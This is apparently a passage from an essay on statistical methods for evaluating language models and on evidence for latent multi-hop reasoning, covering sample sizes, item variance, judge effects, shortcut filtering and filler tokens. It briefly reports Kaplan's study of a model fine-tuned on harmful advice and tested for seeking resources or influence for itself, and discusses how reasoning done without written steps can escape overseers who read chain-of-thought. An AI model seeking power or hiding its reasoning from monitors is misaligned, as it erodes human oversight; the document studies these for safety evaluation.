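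People also get faster at pressing the key, and they may speed up most on the sentences they read slowly at first. The gap between hard and easy sentences would then close even if nobody learned anything about grammar. To separate this speedup from learning, Fine and colleagues gave one group of readers sentences with relative clauses and another group unrelated filler sentences, then measured the garden-path effect in both. The effect was smaller in the first group, but with 80 readers the interaction was not quite significant (p = .08).

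Harrington Stack and colleagues (2018), in *A failure to replicate rapid syntactic adaptation in comprehension*, calculated from the 2013 data that a similar study would need four times the readers and twice the items to reach 95% power. They tested 423 readers. The garden-path effect shrank over the experiment, as before, but the difference between the groups was not significant. But their calculation relied on data from the study whose result was in doubt. If the 2013 estimate was too large, even 423 readers would be too few. Fine's co-author Jaeger and others replied in 2019 that the new data supported adaptation when properly analysed.

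Prasad and Linzen (2021), in *Rapid Syntactic Adaptation in Self-Paced Reading*, first confirmed that slow sentences speed up more than fast ones, which could explain a shrinking garden-path effect. They then compared two groups again, recruiting 828 readers and keeping 642. The garden-path effect was 14.1 ms after fillers and 5.7 ms after garden-path sentences, a significant difference of 8.4 ms (p = .001).

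The group that had read only fillers was also about 8% slower overall, but that would turn 5.7 ms into 6.1 ms, not 14.1 ms, so it does not explain the result. A different check is harder to reconcile with adaptation. In the group that saw garden-path sentences, reading times fell by 57 ms for those sentences and by 74 ms for fillers of similar initial difficulty. If readers were adapting to the grammar, the garden-path sentences should have shown the larger drop. Prasad and Linzen conclude that the effects of task practice and adaptation to grammar may not simply add together, although researchers had assumed that they do.

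If 8.4 ms is the true difference, a study with their design needs between 400 and 800 readers for 80% power. Detecting a difference in adaptation, for instance between two kinds of relative clause, could take more than 1,200. The result from 423 readers is therefore compatible with an effect the size of Prasad and Linzen's. Sample size explains this failed replication better than a boundary condition does, because it doesn't require a relevant difference between the two studies' readers or sentences.

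### What a non-significant result can show

Vasishth and colleagues describe a hypothetical experiment that estimates an effect at 77 ms, and then the same experiment with an estimate of 40 ms. The standard error is 30 ms in both cases. The first result is significant (p = .01) and the second is not (p = .18), so many researchers would call the effect real in the first case and absent in the second. But if the estimates came from two separate studies, the difference between them would be 37 ms with a standard error of about 42 ms, which is no evidence that the effects differ.

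Researchers who want to argue that an effect is absent or negligible have to show that they would have noticed it. One way is to state the smallest effect that the study could reliably detect. For 80% power at the 5% level, this is

smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

If a study's standard error is 15 ms, its smallest detectable effect is 42 ms, so it could easily miss an effect of 10 or 20 ms. Halving the smallest detectable effect takes four times as many independent observations.

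An equivalence test checks whether an effect is too small to matter. The researcher first chooses a margin, such as 20 ms in either direction, and then tests whether the effect is reliably above −20 ms and reliably below +20 ms. The effect passes if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. An estimate of 5 ms with a standard error of 15 ms has an interval from about −20 to 30 ms, so it fails the test and the result is inconclusive. With a standard error of 5 ms, the interval runs from about −3 to 13 ms, and the researcher can call the effect negligible by that standard.

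Choosing the margin takes judgment. Vasishth and colleagues used ±20 ms for total reading time because outright grammatical errors produce effects of only about 100–150 ms. They preregistered a rule to keep adding readers until the 95% interval was at most 40 ms wide. Unlike stopping when a result becomes significant, this rule doesn't favour large estimates. The final interval for their main interaction, −11 to 26 ms, extended beyond the margin. A 20 ms margin may also be too wide for some theories, because several real effects in this field appear to be smaller.

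Bayes factors, used earlier for the brain response to "a" and "an", can also support a claim of no effect, but the result depends on the effect size chosen as the alternative. If the estimate is 5 ms with a standard error of 15, the data are equally probable under no effect and under a true effect of 10 ms, but nearly 800 times as probable under no effect as under an effect of 60 ms. Reporting that a Bayes factor favours no effect therefore means little unless the researcher states the alternative.

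Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applies similar methods to AI safety tests. Kaplan fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, 75% of it subtly harmful, and tested whether the model became more inclined to seek resources or influence for itself. The fine-tuned model gave 1.2 percentage points fewer acceptable answers than a version trained only on good advice, with a 95% interval for the difference from −3.2 to +1.4. The test could detect a change of 3.2 points, and the interval lies within a margin of ±5 points, although Kaplan did not set that margin before taking the measurements.

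This null result is much more informative than a bare "not significant". By contrast, Kaplan's separate test of harmful requests had only 35 questions and could have missed a change of nearly 15 points. The equivalence test showed that the change was small, but it covered only the setting where the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. When Kaplan switched this reasoning off, the same trained model's rate of acceptable answers was 30 points lower than its counterpart's.

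### Sentences are samples too

The standard error in these calculations is correct only if the researcher has counted the independent observations correctly. The psychologist Herbert Clark pointed out in 1973, in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, that language researchers often hadn't. Suppose they compare how fast people recognise nouns and verbs, using 20 of each. If the 20 nouns happen to be unusually easy, every participant will respond faster to them. Testing more people makes this chance difference more statistically significant, because they all see the same nouns.

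A test that treats only people as a sample asks whether new people would show the same difference with the same 40 words. Researchers usually want to know about nouns and verbs in general, so they have to treat the words as a sample too. Clark recommended a combined test, min F′, which uses the by-participants statistic F1 and the by-items statistic F2:

min F′ = (F1 × F2) / (F1 + F2)

The combined test is cautious, and a result can fail it after passing both separate tests. Tabor and Hutchins's digging-in result had F1 = 9.20 and F2 = 4.61, both significant. Combining them gives 3.07, or p ≈ .08. The evidence that digging-in would generalise to new readers and new sentences at the same time was therefore weaker than it appeared from the two separate tests, even before anyone asked about sentence endings.

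Researchers now usually fit a single statistical model that includes both kinds of variation. In a simplified form, the effect of a manipulation on reader i and item j is

effect = δ + rᵢ + sⱼ + noise

Here δ is the average effect, rᵢ is how far this reader's effect differs from it, and sⱼ is the same for the item. If R readers each see S items in both versions, the standard error of the average effect satisfies

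SE² = σᵣ²/R + σₛ²/S + σₑ²/(R × S)

where the three σ's are the standard deviations of the reader differences, the item differences and the noise. Adding readers shrinks the first and third terms but leaves the second alone. If the effect varies between items with a standard deviation of 30 ms, 24 items give a standard error of at least 30/√24, or 6.1 ms, however many people take part. The smallest detectable effect is then at least 17 ms. Only more items, or items that behave more alike, can bring it down.

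### Ten thousand answers to twenty prompts

The same mistake is easier to make with language models, because repeated answers are so cheap. Suppose a researcher writes 20 prompts and samples 500 answers to each. The model is right about half the time overall, but its accuracy varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Treating the 10,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of

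√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005, or 0.5 points

But the 500 answers to one prompt all share that prompt's difficulty. The variance between prompts is 0.10² = 0.01, which leaves an average variance of 0.24 within prompts. The correct standard error for prompts of this kind is

√(0.01/20 + 0.24/10,000) = 0.023, or 2.3 points

The standard error is more than four times as large as it would be if the 10,000 answers were independent. They give about as much precision as 480 answers to 480 different prompts. Sampling more answers to the same prompts would reduce the standard error to 2.2 points at best, while spreading the same 10,000 answers over more prompts would reduce it much further.

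| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 100 | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.6 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 points |

The 0.5-point figure for 20 prompts is still about right for someone who wants to know the model's accuracy on exactly those 20 prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a given benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents. Most claims about what a model can do concern the wider set. For example, a claim that a model can combine two facts internally is meant to apply to more than the pairs of facts in the test.

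The prompts may not be independent either. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, looks at benchmarks with several questions about the same passage, or the same question in several languages. One reading test, DROP, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. Kaplan similarly had 180 prompts, which were 30 questions in six wordings each, and treated the 30 questions as the independent units.

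Kaplan also checked the error bars by having each model answer every question twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers was zero. The 95% intervals for self-interest wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the expected 5%. This confirms that the method properly accounts for random variation in a model's answers, but not that the 30 questions represent self-interested behaviour well.

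Setting the temperature to 0 does not solve the problem and can make it worse, as Miller shows with a true/false example. If the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions, always taking the more likely answer makes the model either always right or always wrong on each question. This triples the variance between questions, and sampling each question repeatedly can't reduce it.

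### When repeated answers do help

Repeating each question is more useful when researchers compare two models, or two prompts, on the same questions. A hard question tends to be hard for both, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of its difficulty. Suppose the difference between two models has a standard deviation across 20 questions of only 3 points instead of 10. With many answers per question, the standard error can then approach 3/√20, or about 0.7 points.

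*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared models in this way on many benchmarks and usually found more variation among repeated answers to the same question than between questions. Averaging repeated answers could therefore make comparisons much more sensitive. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between typical models has to reach about 11 points to be significant if the analyst ignores the pairing and uses one answer per problem. With paired scores and averaging, 2 to 4 points can be enough. Wang also warns that rerunning a test with new random seeds captures only the variation in answers, not how the results would change with a different set of questions.

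Miller gives a formula for planning such comparisons. For n questions with K answers from each model, the smallest detectable difference is

2.8 × √[(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n]

where ω² is the variance between questions in the true difference between the models, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two models' answers to a given question. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. In another, where repeated answers would not vary at all, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. Many experiments on latent reasoning or planning use fewer items than that, so they can establish large effects but not small ones.

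*evalci* (2026), a software library that calculates error bars for model evaluations, describes all its statistical routines as decades old and notes that many standard language-processing tests are too small for the effects researchers report from them.

### Judges and wordings

Adding more questions will not average out the effect of choosing a particular model to score the answers, or of using only one wording of the instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured these effects on a safety benchmark by having three judge models score 141 responses under several wordings of the scoring prompt. Differences between the judges' average scores accounted for 44% of the variance in the final estimate, disagreements about particular responses for another 17%, and the wording of the scoring prompt for less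 than half a percent.

In Messing's safety and political-ideology examples, ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than ones that allowed for these choices, so the correct error bars were two to three times as wide. Using three judges and three wordings would cut the safety benchmark's standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Keeping three judges but using five wordings and eight repeats of everything would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

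Three judges are too few to estimate precisely how much judges differ in general, although Messing got similar results after leaving out each one in turn. The largest source of variation also depends on the test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that needs no judge, differences between questions were the largest source. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot study that varies every factor, to identify the largest source before running the full experiment.

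A pilot is a less reliable guide to the size of an effect. Kaplan's preliminary study covered seven kinds of behaviour and found a drop of about 18 points in one of them, self-interest. Because that result had influenced what to study next, Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiment. The drop there was 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17. Researchers who follow up the largest effect in a small study can expect it to shrink somewhat because of the significance filter.

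### Training runs and related models

For a claim about a training method, the number of independent observations is the number of training runs, because each trained model is one outcome of a partly random process. If a researcher trains one network on harmful advice and another on good advice, the difference between them may partly reflect the random seeds. Testing both networks on thousands of questions would measure that difference very precisely, but it wouldn't show whether new training runs would reproduce it.

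Kaplan repeated some of the training with a second seed. With reasoning on, the Qwen model trained only on harmful advice gave 12.1 points fewer acceptable answers in one run and 12.4 in the other. This agreement is reassuring, but two runs are too few to estimate well how much a third might differ. For a claim about one released model, other seeds don't matter, just as a claim about one patient doesn't require data from other patients.

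Comparing several released models can support a broader claim than testing one, but models from the same family are not fully independent observations. Maina-Kilaas and Levy treated 16 language models as participants in their digging-in study, so that the results would not depend on the peculiarities of one model. The 16 came from five families: six Pythia models, four Qwen 2.5, three GPT-2, two Gemma 3 and one Mistral. The Pythia models come in three sizes, each trained once on the full data and once on a version with duplicates removed. Any two of them are much more alike than two strangers in a reading experiment.

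The cost of this similarity can be calculated. Suppose the effects in two models from the same family correlate at ρ, and models from different families are independent. For a simple average over all 16, the equivalent number of independent models is

1 / [(1 − ρ)/16 + ρ × (6² + 4² + 3² + 2² + 1²)/16²]

If ρ is 0.8 (an invented figure), the effective number of models is 4.6. The part of the standard error that comes from differences between models should then be nearly twice what an analysis would give if it treated the 16 models as independent participants. The human results are unaffected, but the language models' small reverse effect is less certain than its published probability of 99.35%. The size of this reduction depends on how much of the uncertainty comes from differences between models rather than between sentences.

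Even 4.6 may be too high, because different companies train on overlapping text with similar methods. Wang found that models with similar overall scores tended to get the same questions right and wrong. Nobody drew the 16 models at random from all possible language models, so it is also unclear what population they represent.

Researchers could include model family as a level in the statistical analysis, or average within each family and compare the five averages. Either approach leaves few independent units and wide intervals. They could also follow Messing and treat the models as a deliberate selection, reporting each one's result and limiting the claim to those models. Agreement between a Pythia and a Qwen model is then stronger evidence than agreement between two sizes of Pythia.

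## Ruling out shortcuts: does a model combine two facts without writing the steps?

Testing more questions and more models makes a score more precise, but it doesn't show how a model reached its answers. Suppose researchers ask a model to complete the sentence "In the year Scarlett Johansson was born, the Summer Olympics were hosted in the ...", and it immediately writes "the United States". The model may have used latent reasoning, first retrieving the year, 1984, and then using it to retrieve the host of that year's Games. The year is the bridge between the two facts, and it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

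Two shortcuts lead to the same answer. The model might link Johansson's name directly to "the United States", because she is American and many web pages mention both, as with "Imagine" and Yoko Ono. It might also give that answer whatever name is in the prompt, because "the United States" often follows "the country of".

### Looking for each step inside a network

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for the two steps separately in Llama 2, an older family of models from Meta. They built 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge between the two facts is Stevie Wonder.

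To test the first step, they took the activations at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and calculated how strongly each layer favored the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. Then they repeated the calculation with another song, such as "Thriller". If the model works out who the singer is, the name should score higher with "Superstition". In the best layer, the name scored higher for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% by chance.

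For the second step, the researchers nudged the activations towards Stevie Wonder and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". In the best layer, the predictions moved closer for 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest. Chance was again 50%, which the researchers confirmed with an untrained network.

In the smallest model, both tests succeeded for up to 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. That adds little to the separate results, since two unrelated tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed about 45% of the time. A test also counted as a success if the scores moved even slightly in the right direction. Yang and colleagues described the evidence as substantial for the first step but only moderate for the second and for the whole route, although up to 23% of the prompt types gave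 much stronger results.

The researchers wanted to know whether a two-step route exists, even if another route usually determines the answer. They did not remove prompts that allow a shortcut. A network could represent Stevie Wonder while reading "Superstition" and still get his mother's name from a page that mentions her alongside the song.

### Removing questions that allow a shortcut

Several of the same researchers then built a test to block shortcuts, described in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024). They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and chose pairs that ordinary text rarely combines. They dropped people born in the country that hosted the event, a rule that excludes Johansson. They also dropped people and universities if either of two language models could guess the country from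 the name alone.

Next, the researchers searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections of training text. They used these as a substitute because AI companies rarely publish their own training data. If any document contained both the name in a question and its answer, under any of their alternative names, they removed the question. They also removed some questions of the most common type, which left 7,232.

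The last filter depended on the model being tested. The researchers asked each question again without the name, for instance about the year "the person" was born. If the model was right both times, they excluded the question because the model might have guessed. They also excluded replies that mentioned the bridge before the answer, such as "1984, United States". The final score was the share of correct answers among the remaining questions for which the model knew both facts. Without that last condition, a model that did not know when Johansson was born would seem unable to combine facts.

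Filtering out guessable questions can also hide real reasoning. Suppose a model knows both facts for 100 questions and answers 20 of them correctly, including 10 that it also gets right when the name is removed from the question. The filter removes those 10, so the score falls from 20% to 11% (10 of 90). But the model may have answered some of them by reasoning, even though it could also have guessed them.

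Of the 41 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did best, and their results depended heavily on the type of bridge.

| Type of bridge | Questions in the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The low overall scores mostly reflect the year questions, which make up 96% of the set. With equal numbers of country and year questions, GPT-4o would have averaged about 45%, so no single percentage measures how well it combines facts. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it scored 92.8% overall, so its difficulty was in doing the steps without writing them out.

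The filter may have missed some shortcuts in the country questions, so Yang and colleagues checked them with Google Search. They removed every question whose name and answer appeared together on any page the search found. Five models still had enough questions left to score, and their results fell by only a relative 3% on average. Documents the filter missed therefore don't explain the high scores.

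A looser association is harder to rule out. One question asks for the national anthem of the country where Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is located. Pages about the university and pages about the anthem probably share many Philippine names and places, even if no page mentions both. A network might use this shared vocabulary to connect the university to the anthem without first identifying the Philippines, the bridge between the two facts. However, in a small Mistral model, the researchers could read the bridge from the activations more often for country questions than for year questions, which favours a real intermediate step. They suspect that training text combines facts about countries more often than facts about years, but they have not tested this.

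Without the filters, a similar set of questions produced scores about three times as high. For 85% of the questions in an older test about celebrities, the name and the answer appeared together in at least one document in a single public collection.

The researchers could check for shortcuts directly in OLMo 7B because its developers have published all its training text in order. They found 110 questions for which the model could recall both facts at some stage of training, never appeared to be guessing, and had never been trained on text where the name and the answer appeared together. It answered 13 of them correctly at some stage, 12 of them only after it had learned both facts, which is the order we would expect from latent reasoning. But 13 is a small number, and testing the model at 557 stages gave it many chances to be right by luck.

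### Teaching models invented facts

Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown training text by inventing the facts, so no web page could contain the answers. They trained models on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked for the birthplace of Russ's spouse. For 450 of the 693 such chains of facts, they also trained the models on the two-step question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts in general. They used the other 243 chains to test whether the models had learned to do this.

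All four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the individual facts and usually combined them correctly when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. The researchers could check for a partial effect in two of the models and found none, since both assigned the right city no higher probability than a random city from the test.

The order in which a network stores the two facts does not seem to explain the failure by itself. A network that stored them in the wrong order would identify Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But if networks stored facts in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be near 50%. The researchers also forced the right order by training the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, and accuracy stayed near chance. Extra training that rewarded the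 network for representing the bridge did not help either.

The models did much better when only one of the two facts was invented. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B the favourite programming languages of fictional people, then asked who had created each person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly without writing anything first. Since it can't combine facts it doesn't know, this is roughly 30% of the questions it could have answered by reasoning.

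This is better evidence of latent reasoning than a filtered set of real questions can provide. No document could have linked a fictional person to the real creator of a language, and always guessing a popular language would not have produced scores so far above chance.

Models also succeeded when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is weaker evidence, because a document that mentions both Russ and Showing lets the network link them directly, which is the shortcut Yang and colleagues had tried to filter out. With both facts in the prompt, a model still has to combine them, but it doesn't have to recall either from memory.

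Because of these results, Balesni and colleagues warn that a test can mislead in either direction. Someone who tested only real facts might mistake memorised answers for reasoning (a false success), and someone who ran only the experiment with two invented facts might conclude that models can't combine facts without writing the steps (a false failure). The false failure could be more dangerous, because developers who supervise models by reading their reasoning would trust the written steps too much.

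The false failure arose because the researchers could not remove the shortcut without also changing how the models learned the facts. Invented facts rule out memorised answers, but the models learned them in a short burst of extra training instead of from years of varied text, which may affect how a network stores them. The researchers suggest that a network may learn to produce "Hay" as an answer without learning to use Hay to look up another fact, but they have not established why one real fact makes such a difference.

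Other controlled studies also report failures. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), a model almost always failed to give the birthday of someone's friend for people in a held-out group, even if it knew who the friend was and when that friend was born. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models trained for the study were near chance on a very simple two-step question about birth years. Only the largest, with eight billion parameters, reached about 50%, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of background text came with the question. This suggests that success depends partly on model size, but the facts being combined matter too. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes such failures as unstable across subjects and settings.

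### Larger and newer models

Most of these experiments used models that are now old or small. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested larger ones with questions built around numbers. In one, the model has to name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. It has to recall the atomic number before it can identify the winner. In a three-step version, it might also have to say when the winner was born.

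| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance with four steps. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini include a boost from meaningless extra text in the prompt.

Greenblatt paired facts that people have little reason to mention together, rather than searching training text as Yang and colleagues had. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Greenblatt also avoided phrases such as "17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson, reducing a two-step question to one step. These precautions make shortcuts an unlikely explanation for a score of 60%.

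The Gemini result is also less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of each reply and counted any reply returned with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it. Most of the gap between Gemini and Opus 4 also disappeared with more familiar facts, as Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% and Gemini fell from 60% to 53%.

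To find out which part of the task was difficult, Greenblatt also gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables with all the facts it needed. When the prompt repeated the tables and the question, the model answered every two-step and three-step question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-step ones. It could do this by matching words in the tables, without knowing anything about the subject. The result suggests that recalling facts in the right sequence is much harder for the model than following a chain of facts in the prompt.

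In September 2026, Subramani compared two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on 24 invented questions, collecting at least 20 answers per question from each model. OpenAI recorded no reasoning tokens for any answer. Four of the questions ask which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the person a certain city's airport is named after, and the four questions differ in how they identify the city.

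| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The last capital down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The design is useful because each row adds a step and leaves the rest of the question unchanged. Astra's accuracy fell from 100% to 20% as steps were added, though the drop from 70% to 62% could easily be due to chance. If Astra had memorised the final answers, the extra steps should have made little difference. Longer descriptions may also be harder to understand for other reasons, and Subramani accepts that the model may skip some steps.

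Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 questions. But several questions are variants of one another, so there are fewer than 24 independent items, and Subramani describes the test as unsystematic. The test shows that Astra can answer some long-chain questions that Sol can't, but it doesn't give a reliable average for either model.

Subramani suspects that Astra benefits from looping, in which a network passes its activations through the same layers more than once. If the network needed a fact too late in the first pass to retrieve it, it could do so in the second. Looping would fit the results, but Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, treats reports of Astra's looped design as rumours. Astra and Sol may also differ in size, training and much else, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of looping.

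### What 128 correct answers to one question show

In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. As a test, Gao proposed asking a model to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro this question 128 times each, and both answered correctly every time.

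The 128 correct answers in a row are strong evidence that the model reliably gets this one question right. If its true success rate were 97%, it would do this only about 2% of the time. But the result is only weak evidence about similar questions. A model that always gets half of them right and always gets the rest wrong would have a 50% chance of a perfect score on a randomly chosen question asked 128 times. For a model that always gets 85% of them right, the chance would be 85%. A perfect score is therefore only 1.7 times as likely from the better model, and asking the same question another thousand times would not change that.

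Greenblatt therefore also tested many questions of the same form and a harder question from Gao: which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube?

| Question | Model | Gao's question | Similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two facts | Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 91.5% |
| Add two facts | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 85.1% |
| Add two facts, then name the element | Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 36.0% |
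| Add two facts, then name the element | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 7.3% |

With the harder question, Gao's example made Gemini look more than twice as good as it was on similar questions, and made Opus 4.5 look unable to answer any of them. Greenblatt notes that the cube question is probably easier than most because six is a small, familiar number.

Gao's questions had also been public for years, so the answers could have been in a model's training data. Testing the model on new questions of the same form largely removes that worry, but collecting more of its answers to the original questions cannot.

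Even a perfect score on many questions about uranium and Euler would not establish two-step reasoning of the kind in the Johansson question, because the network can retrieve 92 and 76 at the same time and then add them. It doesn't need either fact to find the other. In the element question, the network does need the sum before it can name the element, and both models did far worse on it. Greenblatt also found that models were better at adding several remembered facts than at following a chain with the same number of facts.

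### Repeated questions and filler tokens

Filler tokens are meaningless text, such as a row of dots or a list of numbers, placed between a question and its answer. On Greenblatt's two-step questions, inserting the numbers from 1 to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. On three-step questions, Gemini rose from 18% to 34%, but Opus 4 rose only from 5% to 7%. Repeating the question several times worked about as well.

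Older models did not show this effect. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler, but warned that larger models might. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, an earlier article by Greenblatt, confirmed this in December 2025. On 907 fairly easy competition math problems, counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51% (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷). Five copies of the problem and 300 words of mock Latin each had the same effect, so the numbers themselves did not help the model.

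In the same article, Greenblatt tested 17 models on generated arithmetic problems and found uneven effects. Filler significantly helped five models, hurt one and made no significant difference to the other eleven, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. Repeating the problem helped eight and hurt one. One of those eight gains (p = .03) and the loss (p = .04) were only narrowly significant and could be due to chance, but most of the gains were much too large for that.

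Meaningless filler text can help because each filler token passes through all the layers, and later tokens can use the results. This allows the network to do more computation before it has to answer. But in an ordinary network, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so filler allows more computation in parallel but adds no layers for taking one step after another. The gain on a chain of facts might come from more reliable recall of each fact.

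Another explanation is that extra text simply changes how the model responds to the prompt. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found that the benefit depended on the type of filler, the task, the model and the number of worked examples in the prompt. When one Qwen model did multiplication, the fillers that did the most harm with no examples gave the largest gains with five or ten examples. With another Qwen model, lists of animals or fruits cut accuracy from about 90% to nearly zero, mostly because the model stopped giving short answers.

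In a more direct test, Baherwani and colleagues used multiplication problems without examples and blocked the filler tokens from attending to anything before them, including the question. The gain remained. Since the network could not have used the filler tokens to work on the problem, the benefit in that case must have come from something else, such as a change in where the network directs its attention. They therefore don't attribute all gains from filler to extra computation.

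In other tasks, models do seem to use the filler to work on the question. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task included questions such as what the last letter of an Indian state's capital is, where the capital is the bridge between the two facts. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. The gain disappeared when the filler came before the question, where the models couldn't use it to work on a question they hadn't yet read.

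The researchers could also read intermediate results from the activations at the filler tokens. In a simpler task, where the model added a number to one remembered fact, they replaced those activations with ones from a question about a different fact. With 100 filler dots, the model then gave the other question's answer 13% of the time. The filler tokens therefore carried information that affected the answer, although most answers did not switch completely.

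DeepSeek V3 showed no significant gain from filler on Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, but its score on this simple addition task rose from 54% to about 72%. The results don't conflict, because the tasks and prompts differ, but they do show that one task isn't enough to determine whether a model uses filler.

### Does the network find the bridge first?

If a network works through a two-step question in order, the bridge should appear in an earlier layer than the answer. Brauer and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Biran and colleagues found this pattern, with the bridge appearing in early layers and the second step taking place in later ones. Copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. In those cases, the network had probably found the bridge too late to look up the second fact.

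In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order holds in longer chains. They used questions with two to four steps and recorded the first layer in which they could read each fact from the activations of GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They included only questions that the model answered correctly and for which it could recall every fact.

For two-step questions, the bridge became readable before the answer, as expected. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge became readable at layer 4.6 on average, at the end of the name in the question, and the answer at layer 10.1, at the end of the question. With four steps, the answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and found that it was more common with more steps.

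They conclude that early layers recall many facts related to the question, including possible answers, and later layers select among them, so a network doesn't always work through a chain one fact at a time. Their interventions suggest that this early recall influences the final answer, especially in weaker models.

But a shortcut would also make the answer appear before the bridge. Yang and colleagues removed questions whose names and answers might have appeared together in training, but Liu and colleagues did not, so some of the inversions may come from memorised pairs. Repeating the analysis on filtered questions, or on chains with an invented first fact, would help separate the two explanations. The averages also depend on the first layer in which a fact can be read, and readings from early layers are noisy, although Liu and colleagues tried to filter out false matches.

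A network may also use both routes for the same question. Balesni and colleagues cite Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a two-step route operating alongside shortcuts. Removing shortcuts from a test shows whether the model can manage without them, but not how much it relies on them when they are available.

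## Controls for evidence taken from inside the network

Researchers need access to a network's activations to find two routes at work on the same question. With a copy of the network, they can put a chosen word into its memory, or rerun it from just before a word with a different word in its place, as often as they like. Psycholinguists can't do either with a human reader. The three main methods are probes, steering and activation patching, and each supports a stronger claim than the one before.

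### What each method can establish

Researchers can train a probe, like the one in Tran's study of confidence, on activations from one place in the network. They pair each set of activations with a known fact, such as the number of words in a list, and test how well the probe predicts that fact for inputs left out of its training. A high score shows that the information is present there in an easily readable form, but the network may never use it.

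Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, illustrate how a probe can predict a model's later output even when the model isn't planning. Their example is a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When the model has just written 4, a probe could predict that it will write 10 three steps later, because the current number determines all the later ones. But the model can produce the sequence without planning, by adding two each time. Hanna and Ameisen object to earlier studies that treated successful probing of future text as proof of planning.

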